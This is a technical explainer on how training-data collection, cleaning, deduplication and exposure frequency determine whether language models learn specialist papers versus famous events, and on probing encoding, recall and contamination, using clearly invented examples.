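# Why language models learn famous events better than specialist papers, and how to measure what they know

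## How a published text becomes something a model knows

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on trillions of words of text, after which it can answer many factual questions without searching the web or consulting a document. Researchers call the knowledge it draws on for these answers parametric knowledge. This knowledge is uneven, so a model may easily answer questions about a widely reported event but be unable to answer any about a specialist paper from the same month, even when both were in its training data.

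An election and a laboratory result, both invented, illustrate the contrast. In March 2024 the country of Velmark elects Ilse Toran president with 52.4 percent of the vote, and journalists, bloggers and encyclopedia editors write thousands of separate articles about it. In the same month a small laboratory posts a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) reporting that a soil bacterium fixes 38 percent less nitrogen when the gene *tavR* is deleted. The nitrogen paper exists as one preprint and one abstract page, and twelve later papers cite it.

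### From publication to the training mix

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the fullest public accounts of how text reaches a model. It describes each stage of building a family of open models, and the institute released the data. Developers of closed models disclose far less. Anthropic describes the data behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a few sentences, as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, synthetic data and some user data, with cleaning steps including deduplication and classification. Closed models presumably go through similar stages, but the text lost at each stage is publicly documented only for open corpora.

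Developers first collect text by crawling the web or licensing it from whoever holds it. The Olmo 3 web pages come from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, running to the end of 2024, so the Velmark coverage would fall within that period. The team collected academic PDFs with its own crawler, which obeyed robots.txt (the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers where not to go) and did not bypass paywalls, so it could collect a free preprint but not a later journal version behind a paywall. The cutoff dates also vary by source. The corpus's Wikipedia text stops in March 2023, and its collection of papers from the preprint server arXiv, in their original typesetting source, stops in April 2023. The corpus would therefore contain news articles about the Velmark election but no Wikipedia article, and the nitrogen preprint could enter only as a PDF or a web page.

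Software then has to turn each page into plain text, which is especially hard with PDFs. Ettinger and colleagues started with 238 million PDFs and had 160 million left after text extraction and checks for language and spam. They dropped any document in which their main extraction tool failed on more than one page in 250, so a single failed page was enough to exclude a twelve-page preprint. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a model for scientific work, calls the quality of this step crucial because scientific PDFs contain much that web pages rarely mention.

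Extraction can also damage a paper without removing it. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) notes that RedPajama, an open training corpus, leaves out the separate files that a paper's main file pulls in, so proofs are often incomplete. The arXiv text in Olmo 3 descends from RedPajama and probably has the same gaps. A search of such a corpus would find the paper but could miss the sentence that states its result.

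Developers then filter the collected text and deduplicate it (remove identical or nearly identical texts). Together, these steps cut the Olmo 3 web collection from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Deduplication reduces copies of one wire story about Toran's victory to a single text, but many separately written articles remain. If several sites mirror the nitrogen paper's abstract word for word, only one copy remains.

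Developers sample the training mix from the pool of documents that remain after filtering, so a document can pass every filter and still be left out. The Olmo 3 pool holds 9.31 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the final mix holds 5.93 trillion. Web pages make up 76.1 percent of the mix and academic PDFs 13.6 percent. To set the proportions, Ettinger and colleagues trained many small trial models on different mixes. They left out low-scoring web pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. The arXiv papers went from 21.4 billion tokens in the pool to 50.8 billion in the mix, so the average arXiv paper appears a little over twice.

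### From the training mix to an answer

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output. In training, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, give the standard cost of a text of *n* tokens in bits:

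$$\text{cost} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, and its probability depends on everything before it. Suppose the token after "deletion of *tavR* cuts nitrogen fixation by" is "38". A model that gives "38" a probability of 1/64 has a loss of 6 bits on that token, and one that gives it 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit. Training lowers the total loss over all texts, and most of the possible reduction on the nitrogen paper comes from better predictions of grammar and the ordinary vocabulary of microbiology. The loss on the whole paper can therefore fall a long way while "38" stays as improbable as before.

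An exposure is one occasion in training when the model processes a text that states a given fact. Citations are a poor guide to the number of exposures, because most citing papers will mention the nitrogen paper only in passing. If three of the twelve repeat the figure, then those three, the preprint and the abstract page give at most five exposures, not counting any deliberate repetition, compared with thousands for Toran's victory.

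A training pass, or epoch, is one trip through the whole mix. The team training the larger Olmo 3 model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens of a planned 5.93 trillion, so the model was not trained on about 7 percent of the planned pass. Small research models often get several passes. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on Wikipedia for up to six. They labelled every mention of a person, place or thing so that they could look up the training steps at which two names occurred together. They found that models lost facts as well as gaining them during training. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises earlier experiments which suggest that this happens because each exposure leaves a small change in the weights that decays unless later texts reinforce it.

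Developers then train the model further. For Olmo 3, this meant training on 100 billion tokens chosen mainly to improve mathematics, coding and question answering, then on long documents, and finally post-training. In post-training, the model learns from sample answers, comparisons between answers and rewards for correct ones. The 100-billion-token stage used about 1.2 million of the 28.7 million PDFs in its pool, so a given paper in that pool had roughly a 1 in 24 chance of being used again. Seeing a paper late in training also doesn't ensure that the model learns its contents. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers continued training existing models on new documents. The models learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned entities, and their gains on frequently mentioned ones were brief.

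Finally, someone asks the model, with search switched off, how much the loss of *tavR* reduces nitrogen fixation. The question is worded differently from the preprint, and that alone may affect the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates encoding from recall, which an ordinary test score combines. A fact is encoded if the model completes it in a context like the one it was trained on, for instance when the tester supplies the nitrogen paper's abstract up to the word "by". It is recalled if the model produces it in answer to an ordinary question without that context. Both tests are probes, which are questions or measurements used to find out whether a model knows something.

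### Four states of a paper

After all this the nitrogen paper can be in one of four states with respect to a given model.

| State | What happened | Completing the abstract | Ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the corpus | Crawling, extraction, filtering or sampling removed it | Fails | Fails |
| Present but not learned | The model processed it, and the result left no usable trace | Fails | Fails |
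| Encoded but not recalled | The weights hold the result, and only a familiar context brings it out | Succeeds | Fails |
| Recalled | The result comes out in answer to a plain question | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Both probes give the same results for a paper missing from the training data as for one that was included but not learned. Distinguishing the two requires a searchable training corpus, which outsiders have for Olmo 3 but not for the leading closed models. The table also leaves out lucky guesses and sound inference, either of which can produce a right answer about a paper the model never processed. Strictly, the states apply to single facts, so a model might recall the nitrogen paper's title and topic without having learned the 38 percent figure.

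A publication date does not show which state a paper is in either. The reported cutoff is the date that a developer gives as the end of a model's training data. The effective cutoff is the date at which the model's demonstrated knowledge of a particular source or topic ends, so one model can have several. Some developers hint at this difference. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, for example, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, though both are January 2026. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that a stated cutoff is not a list of training documents. *Reconstruction* (2026), which tests whether models can recover research ideas, therefore treats a publication date before the cutoff as showing only that the paper could have been in the corpus. The nitrogen paper, published two years before a model's reported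 cutoff, could be in any of the four states.

### Four explanations for the gap

There are four possible explanations for why models know specialist papers poorly. The coverage view is that the papers never reached the training mix, or reached it only in pieces. The frequency view is that the papers were included, but the model saw their results too few times. The variety view is that a model needs rewordings to learn a fact (texts that state it in different words, order or context), and a specialist result has hardly any. The recall view is that the model stored the result but doesn't produce it when asked an ordinary question.

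All of these causes can partly apply to the same paper. The nitrogen preprint's full text might be lost at extraction, so that the model sees only the abstract page, a handful of times in nearly identical words, and learns it too weakly to answer a plain question about it. The causes are also hard to separate in ordinary text, because the model's thousands of exposures to Toran come in thousands of different wordings. Experimenters can separate them by planting facts in training data. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that small models' accuracy on invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating one source text helped only up to about 20 exposures, while with paraphrases larger models kept improving up to about 40. The two set-ups differ too much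 to compare the numbers directly, but five exposures is low by either standard.

### Prediction or memory

The distinction matters when a researcher tests whether a model can predict experimental results. Suppose the researcher asks what deleting *tavR* will do. If the model has already learned the paper's result, it may answer correctly from memory. Evaluators call this contamination, which means that knowledge of a test item gained in training distorts the test's results.

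In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) gave four models the designs of 675 late-stage cancer trials and asked how likely each trial was to be completed. Fezzi scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one, where 0.5 is chance. Without the enrolment figures, which give away part of the outcome, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.899 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.844. But from design details alone, with the title and registry number removed, Claude also returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69 percent of the trials and GPT-5.5 for 63 percent. Nobody can work out that number from a trial's design, so models can know specialist material, at least when it is in a large public registry.

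On 136 other trials, whose status became final only after GPT-5.5's reported cutoff, the scores fell to 0.722 and 0.647. They could have fallen because the models could no longer rely on memory, or because these trials were harder to predict. Fezzi tried to separate the two explanations by looking at trials that finished between the two models' cutoffs, whose outcomes only Claude could have seen. If memory were responsible, Claude's lead should have been larger on these trials than on trials too recent for either model, but it was 0.010 on the former and 0.237 on the latter. This evidence is weak because the recent group had only 43 trials, nine of them stopped. Fezzi also notes that a model did not necessarily see every outcome it could have seen.

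A model can also give correct answers about a paper it has never seen. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026), in *BioStudyBench*, gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers published after its cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85 percent of the findings, yet it matched the direction and statistical significance of 83 percent of those that were not null. Someone who took every correct direction as a sign of memory would therefore throw out many usable papers. In the invented case, a model could easily guess that nitrogen fixation falls, but not that it falls by 38 percent.

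Evaluators often use publication dates to exclude papers a model may have memorised. *SciPredict* (2026) draws its 405 prediction tasks from studies published after March 31, 2025, and treats that as ruling out leakage. That date no longer rules out leakage for a model such as Claude Opus 5.5, which has a reported cutoff of June 2026. Other evaluators question the models directly. Wen and colleagues screened papers by title for signs of memorisation before testing whether models could arrive at the same ideas. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), researchers asked five models about ten recent papers each, and no model recognised any of them. The researchers concede that this check cannot detect latent or paraphrased memory, or memory of a paper's method, so a model that had encoded a result but could not recall it would have passed.

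## The coverage view: much specialist writing is lost before training

On the coverage view, models know specialist papers poorly mainly because the papers are hard to collect, easy to damage and report findings that few other texts repeat. Suppose that collection and cleaning lose nine of every ten texts at random. There would then be a 59 percent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of losing all five texts that report the nitrogen result, but practically no chance of losing all of a thousand articles about Toran's victory. Real losses are less random than this, but they are still more likely to remove every account of a specialist result than every account of a famous event.

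### Paywalls, crawlers and licences

Most papers reach even a large open corpus only as abstracts. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open 70-billion-parameter model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the total word count and average length for each source. Dividing the total by the average gives about 68 million abstracts but only 7.3 million full texts from S2ORC, a collection of academic papers compiled by the Allen Institute for AI. For PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, the figures are about 23 million abstracts and 4.6 million full texts. Paywalls are presumably a main reason there are fewer full texts. An S2ORC abstract averages 166 words and a full text about 7,600. The nitrogen paper's abstract would probably include the 38 percent figure, but a corpus with only the abstract would lack any result that appears only in the paper's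 fourth table.

Papers that are free to read can still be hard to download. In *SciLaD*, Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tried to download about 37.5 million PDFs using Unpaywall, an index of legally free papers, and obtained 31.7 million. Some links were incomplete or led to a landing page, and the largest publishers often restrict automated access even to their open-access papers.

General web crawls don't make up the difference. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Common Corpus* that these crawls mostly collect HTML pages, so they pick up a paper's abstract page and miss the PDF. Their own corpus of about 2 trillion tokens relies heavily on large PDF collections. When they compared it with the top 1,000 domains in FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, less than 2 percent of the pages overlapped.

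Site owners are also blocking crawlers. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 9.5 percent of sampled websites disallow the crawler that supplies Common Crawl, while 4.0 percent disallow Google's search crawler. More sites now block OpenAI's training crawler than when the company announced it in mid-2023. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45 percent of C4, another common web corpus.

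However, these restrictions affect news at least as much as science. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and finds that the reputable ones block AI crawlers more often, by a growing margin. Blocking therefore also removes accounts of the Velmark election, and it widens the gap only because so many other accounts of the election remain. It has little effect on arXiv or PubMed Central, the free archive of full biomedical papers, because both offer bulk downloads.

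Developers can also pay for access. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* notes that some news outlets block every popular AI crawler except one, which they allow under a licensing agreement. In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) describe large companies making exclusive content deals worth hundreds of millions. A similar deal with a journal publisher could add paywalled papers to a closed model's training data, so figures from open corpora may overstate how much specialist writing closed models miss.

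Some builders of open corpora leave out papers they could easily download, because the licence doesn't allow free reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus built entirely from public-domain and openly licensed text. Authors on arXiv choose their own licence, and only 321,336 papers qualified, about 13 percent of the 2.5 million on the server. Baack and colleagues put the share at about 15 percent. arXiv waives its rights in all abstracts, so the Common Pile also includes the abstracts of the other papers.

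The rule excludes much less in biomedicine, where 4.1 million full texts from PubMed Central qualified. Other developers are less strict about arXiv. Dividing word counts in the same way gives about 1.8 million arXiv papers for K2-V2, more than five times as many as in the Common Pile.

### Extraction and filtering

Text extraction can lose a paper's main result even when the paper itself is kept. To read their PDFs, Foppiano and colleagues used a program called Grobid, which is about 400 times faster than a vision-based alternative they considered. They then dropped all equations and the bodies of all tables, because they couldn't be sure that these had been extracted correctly. A biology paper that states its main number in a sentence loses fairly little this way, but a mathematics paper whose theorem is an equation may lose the theorem, and a chemistry paper could lose all its measurements.

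Most arXiv papers also come with their source in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Using the source avoids the errors of reading a PDF, but a paper's source can be split across several files, which is the problem that left RedPajama with incomplete proofs. In *ArXiv-to-Model*, Gupta (2026) trained a small model on raw arXiv source and joined all the LaTeX files in each paper's archive to avoid this problem. Gupta still lost papers to malformed files and unusual layouts, and found that preprocessing decisions affected the amount of usable text more than the raw supply did.

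Gupta and the K2 team both removed reference lists. Twelve papers cite the nitrogen preprint, so removing their lists deletes its title and authors from up to twelve places and leaves only brief mentions in the running text. A model trained on such data might learn the finding without learning which paper reported it.

Filters can also wrongly reject technical writing. Gupta found that an automatic language check, when run too early, rejected valid papers because they contained so many symbols. The K2 team filtered S2ORC abstracts with a score based on how common their words are. This catches garbled text, but an abstract full of gene names will also score lower than ordinary prose. Baack and colleagues warn that the banned-word lists developers use to remove offensive pages can also remove medical articles about anatomy.

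The total loss varies greatly between pipelines. Foppiano and colleagues started with about 20 million English papers and had 11 million after filtering and deduplication. Many of the deleted files were presumably duplicates of papers held in several repositories, so probably far fewer than nine million papers were lost. Kandpal and colleagues kept about 95 percent of their arXiv papers and 94 percent of their PubMed papers, compared with 74 percent of news articles and 13 percent of general web pages. These figures count against the coverage view, since cleaning removed a smaller share of the papers than of the news.

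### How deduplication treats copies and rewordings

Deduplication software usually compares documents by the word sequences they share. Foppiano and colleagues used sequences of five words and looked for documents that were at least 75 percent similar. Their method estimates a standard measure of similarity, the number of sequences found in both documents divided by the number found in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

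Three invented one-sentence reports show how this works:

- **A:** Ilse Toran won the Velmark presidency with 52.4 percent of the vote
- **B:** Ilse Toran won the Velmark presidency with 52.4 percent of the vote on Sunday
- **C:** Voters in Velmark chose Ilse Toran as president, giving her 52.4 percent

Report A has twelve words and therefore eight five-word sequences. Report B has ten five-word sequences, including all eight from A, so their similarity is 8/10, or 0.8, and the software keeps only one of them. Report C states the same fact as A but shares no five-word sequence with it, so their similarity is zero and the software keeps both.

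Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so Foppiano and colleagues used a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each word sequence into an arbitrary number, and the software records the smallest number that each document produces. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity, *J*. The software repeats this with 112 different hash functions and estimates *J* from the share of matches. Reports A and B would match on about 90 of the 112.

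The length of the sequences affects which documents count as duplicates. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 percent of their 20-word sequences. A 500-word wire story has 481 such sequences, and changing one word in the middle changes 20 of them. If a local editor changes three words in different parts of the story, the two versions share only 88 percent of their sequences, so both stay in the corpus. Under the rule in *SciLaD*, they would still count as duplicates. The K2 team used 13-word sequences.

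Suppose 400 sites carry the same wire story about Toran's victory and another thousand writers produce their own accounts. Ten sites carry the nitrogen abstract word for word, and the result also appears in the preprint and three citing papers. Before deduplication, 1,400 texts cover the election and 14 cover the nitrogen result, a ratio of 100 to 1. Deduplication leaves 1,001 and 5, a ratio of about 200 to 1. It keeps both the preprint and one copy of the abstract, because a 200-word abstract contains only about 3 percent of the sequences in a 6,000-word paper.

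Deduplication can also narrow the gap. If only 50 of the 1,400 election texts were separately written and the rest were identical copies, the ratio would fall to about 10 to 1. Deduplication widens the gap when copies make up a larger share of the texts about the paper than of the texts about the event. This is probably usual for a major election, which many people write about independently, but a minor news item that exists only as a wire story could lose nearly all its advantage.

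Some developers put part of the repetition back. The K2 team treated the number of copies as a rough sign of quality, so it gave web pages with 101 to 1,000 copies a sampling weight of 8, and those with more than 1,000 a weight of 10. It gave documents from sources other than Common Crawl a weight of 2 if they had any copies. When a web page matched a document in a curated collection, the team kept the curated version. The wire story would therefore have a weight of 8, and the nitrogen abstract would have a weight of 2 if it also appeared in PubMed or S2ORC.

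The team also had a language model write questions and answers about its best web pages and added them to the text of those pages. Pages with these additions make up about 16 percent of the K2-V2 mix. The team did not do this for its separate collections of papers, so news articles gained extra rewordings, which help a model learn, but most papers did not.

### The weight given to papers

The scientific parts of the two corpora differ in size and even more in their share of training. The K2-V2 counts below are again estimates from word totals. The last row gives the share of scientific text in each team's training mix.

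| | Kandpal and colleagues | *K2-V2* |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv full texts | 321,336 | About 1.8 million |
| arXiv abstracts | 2.5 million | No separate set |
| S2ORC full texts | 6.3 million | About 7.3 million |
| S2ORC abstracts | No separate set | About 68 million |
| PubMed Central full texts | 4.1 million | About 4.6 million |
| PubMed abstracts | No separate set | About 23 million |
| Papers and abstracts as a share of the mix | 34 percent | 4.4 percent |

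General English web pages make up about 57 percent of the K2-V2 mix, thirteen times the share of papers. The snapshot dates also favour news, because the web pages run to July 2024 and the paper collections only to late 2023. The mix could therefore include coverage of an election in March 2024 but not the full text of a preprint from the same month.

Kandpal and colleagues gave papers much more weight. They trained a small trial model on each large source, raised the weight of sources that produced better models, and aimed to repeat no source more than six times in a run of one trillion tokens. They repeated the arXiv and S2ORC papers six times but used the PubMed papers only once, so how often they trained on a biology paper depended partly on which archive it came from.

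### Papers that reached the training data

Missing training data is a poor explanation for why a model doesn't know an ordinary arXiv preprint. K2-V2's training data included 1.8 million arXiv papers, about 70 percent of the number Kandpal and colleagues later counted in the archive. Olmo 3's training repeated its arXiv papers a little over twice on average. Kandpal and colleagues note that scientific texts appear in nearly all large training corpora. An open model that doesn't know a 2022 preprint's main result may well have processed the paper several times.

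The Common Pile would allow a more direct test. Its news comes from 20 openly licensed sites and makes up 0.04 percent of the training mix, while papers and abstracts make up 34 percent. If coverage were the main cause of the gap, a model trained on this mix should know the papers better than events that only those news sites covered. The comparison would have to leave out the most famous events, because Wikipedia covers them and the mix repeats Wikipedia six times.

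Kandpal and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the mix and tested them on general benchmarks. Compared with models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text, they did well on academic subjects and worse on everyday common sense. The choice of sources therefore seems to affect a model's broad strengths, but these benchmarks do not test whether it learned the results of individual papers.

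The coverage view is much stronger for results behind paywalls, numbers that appear only in tables, and papers newer than the corpus's scientific collections. For the headline result of a free preprint, it mostly explains why the model had so few exposures to it. How many exposures the model needs to learn the result is a separate question.

Outsiders can't check any of this for the leading closed models. Baack and colleagues write that little is known about the data behind the most popular models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, although Google and Meta disclosed more about earlier ones. They name copyright lawsuits as one reason for the secrecy. The developers generally don't publish which papers they used, whether they had full texts or only abstracts, what their extraction and deduplication removed, or how often they repeated each source. These models probably trained on much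 of arXiv, because documented corpora so often include it, but outsiders can usually only guess whether a particular paper was included.

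## The frequency view: facts are learned when they appear often enough

On the frequency view, a model can be trained on the nitrogen paper and still not learn its result, because the result appears too few times in the training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to test this idea on real training data. The long tail is the very large number of facts that each appear in only a few texts.

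### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how many training documents could have taught a model the answer to a given question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with entity linking software, which matches each name in a text to an entry in a database of people, places and things. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks. The counts are rough. When the team read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent contained enough to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

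They then tested open models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The largest BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when about ten training documents matched the question, and more than 55 percent when about 10,000 did.

On a second question set, people who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so questions about obscure things don't seem to be inherently harder. To test causation directly, Kandpal and colleagues took 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every matching document from a web corpus. They trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on the full corpus and another on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents, so models do seem to learn the answers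 from those documents.

The experiment shows much less about rare facts. Both models did badly on them, so the deletions could not lower accuracy much. The deletions also removed about 30 percent of the corpus, so the second model trained for fewer steps and was slightly weaker overall.

Within the BLOOM family, larger models did better on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, and accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. The team extended that line and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on these questions, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as one quadrillion (10¹⁵). Both figures are extrapolations from one family of models trained on one corpus, based on the assumption that only size will change.

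Gottesman and colleagues later compared several predictors of whether their Wikipedia-trained models would answer a question correctly. The best was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer. It predicted better than counts of either one alone, and better than Wikipedia page views, a common stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data. The models correctly answered about 66 percent of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4 percent of all questions. Increasing the model size from 170 million to a billion parameters helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but made little difference to rarer ones.

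### How exposures add up and fade

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues measured how a single exposure to a passage affects a model over the following training steps, each of which is one update of the weights. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an earlier family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and continued the training with 120 extra passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. In some runs each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, and in others only once. They tested the models with cloze questions, in which the model fills in words removed from a passage.

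The probability of the correct words jumped soon after each exposure, then sank as the model trained on other text. Part of each gain survived until the next exposure, so the gains accumulated. Chang and colleagues describe the fading with a simple formula. If *R(t)* is the share of the gain that remains *t* steps after its peak, then

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where *a* measures how fast the model forgets. The loss depends on the ratio between the two times. If a model loses a quarter of its gain between steps 10 and 100, it loses another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting therefore slows down, but the line still reaches zero eventually.

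The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one, but a model that had already processed 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had processed 170 billion.

The team used these results to propose a learnability threshold, the longest gap between exposures that still lets the gains accumulate. If the gap is longer, each gain disappears before the next exposure, and no amount of further training will teach the model the fact. This is a hypothesis, because the team estimated from the fitted lines when a gain would reach zero and measured probabilities rather than the answers a model would give.

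A simplified calculation shows how much the gap could matter. A model that gives "38" a probability of 1/64 needs 5 more bits to reach 1/2. Suppose that each exposure adds 1 bit and that half of any gain disappears every 10,000 steps. If Toran's "52.4" also starts at 1/64 and appears every 1,000 steps, six exposures add about 5.1 bits and raise its probability just above 1/2. If the nitrogen result appears every 100,000 steps, almost all of each gain disappears before the next exposure. The total gain never gets much above 1 bit, so the probability stays near 1/32 at best, however long training lasts.

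A model can forget even text it has seen many times. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted benchmark questions in the training data of a 124-million-parameter model, repeating some of them 144 times within one early stretch. At first the model answered these questions much better than similar ones it had never seen. After about 12 billion more tokens of new text, this advantage had disappeared. The team also planted questions four times each in the training data of OLMo-7B, which raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, the model had lost 87 percent of that gain.

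New text seems important for forgetting. When the small model instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank but never disappeared.

Some of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The share of an update from step $t_1$ that directly survives to step $t_2$ is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

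where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate (the size of the update) at step *i* and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. In their experiments, Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot even faster than this. They calculated that almost nothing directly remains in OLMo-7B of updates from the first 40 percent of its training, or in Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, of updates from the first 10 percent. They didn't test what the larger model had actually forgotten, and early updates can also leave indirect traces because later ones build on them. Still, a model that processed the nitrogen preprint only in the first weeks of training may have kept very little of it.

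They also found that models remembered a question best when its repeats were spread evenly through training, even compared with having most of them near the end, which complicates the argument about gaps. This can be consistent with a learnability threshold, because spreading out a fixed number of repeats may help as long as the model retains something from one repeat to the next. The gaps in these runs of at most 40 billion tokens are much shorter than in runs of several trillion, where five exposures could be a trillion tokens apart.

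*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulates 10,000 separate memories, a few of which get most of the exposures. All of them shrink by 1.5 percent every 32 updates. At first, longer training lets rarer memories survive, but the shrinkage eventually limits how rare a surviving memory can be. Each memory is a single number, so the simulation shows only that uneven exposure and steady forgetting can produce a frequency threshold, not where that threshold lies in a real model.

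*When to Review* (2026) reports experiments in which TinyLlama, a small language model, trained on new material while reviewing old material. With the same total amount of review, a spaced-repetition schedule gave 23.8 percentage points higher accuracy on the old material than choosing review examples at random. The benefit may not come from timing alone, because a schedule can also repeat some examples more often than others. Ordinary pretraining does not schedule reviews of a specialist paper.

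### How many exposures are enough

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) controlled how many times a model saw each fact. They invented biographies of 20,000 people, each with six facts such as a birth city and an employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. Each biography appeared between 1 and 256 times, depending on the person, with its sentences in random order and each sentence in one of five wordings. They then trained a model of about 40 million parameters on the mixture.

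The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. The nitrogen result, with at most five exposures, would fall in the range where this model learned almost nothing. The test also made recall easier by giving the model the opening of a sentence from the training data. It shows whether a fact was encoded, in the earlier sense, and answering an ordinary question might require more exposures.

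These numbers don't transfer directly to large models, which gain more from each exposure. They also differ from the plateaus near 20 and 1,000 exposures in the earlier experiments, so the number of exposures needed varies by model and by fact.

Lu and Zhang mainly studied whether lower-precision arithmetic changes what a model learns, comparing standard 16-bit arithmetic with an emulated 4-bit format. The 4-bit model's average loss on ordinary web text was only about 2 percent higher, but it needed 1.52 times as many exposures to learn the same facts. At equal loss, it still needed about 1.22 times as many. Two models with almost the same loss can therefore differ in how many rare facts they know.

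### How much a model can hold

Exposure can only help if the weights have room for the fact. If a set of facts contains *F* bits of information and each parameter can store at most *b* bits, then the number of parameters *N* must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{F}{b}$$

The number of bits in a fact depends on how many answers were plausible beforehand. A founding year that could be any of about 500 takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500).

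Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites two estimates of *b*. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li put it at about 2 bits per parameter, from models trained on synthetic facts. Morris and colleagues put it at about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. These estimates describe what a model can store when training goes well. A fact that appears only a few times in the training data may take up little or no space, so the number of bits stored per parameter also depends on how often the model is trained on each fact. Li cites a 2024 estimate, by a different Lu and colleagues, that memorising every fact in Wikidata (a large public database linked to Wikipedia) would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

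Suppose there are 100 million scientific papers with ten results each, and each result takes 9 bits, like a founding year. Storing these 9 billion bits would take at least 4.5 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 2.5 billion at 3.6. This counts only the values, but the model must also store which gene and which bacterium the 38 percent belongs to. If those links made the total ten times larger, the 2-bit estimate would be 45 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion in the largest open model in Li's sample.

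A large model therefore seems to have room for the main results of the scientific literature, and lack of space alone doesn't explain why it misses one of them. But the same weights also hold grammar, reasoning skills and everything else the model has learned, and the calculation assumes that every fact gets enough exposures. If rare exposure cut storage to a hundredth of the 2-bit rate, the same 90 billion bits would need 4.5 trillion parameters.

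### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li uses the capacity argument in reverse, to estimate the size of closed models, which developers rarely disclose. If facts take up space, the number of obscure facts a model can state gives a rough lower limit on its size. These facts must be "incompressible", meaning that a model can't work them out by reasoning.

Li assembled 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, and these were mostly easy because a model can't reliably write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Another 557 came from Wikidata, 345 were about computer scientists, and 97 were added to balance the tiers. To set the tiers, Li tested six models of increasing ability. A question belongs in tier 3, for example, if a 32-billion-parameter model answers it correctly and a 7.6-billion-parameter model doesn't.

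| Tier | First of the six models to answer correctly | Gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None of them | 2.2 points |

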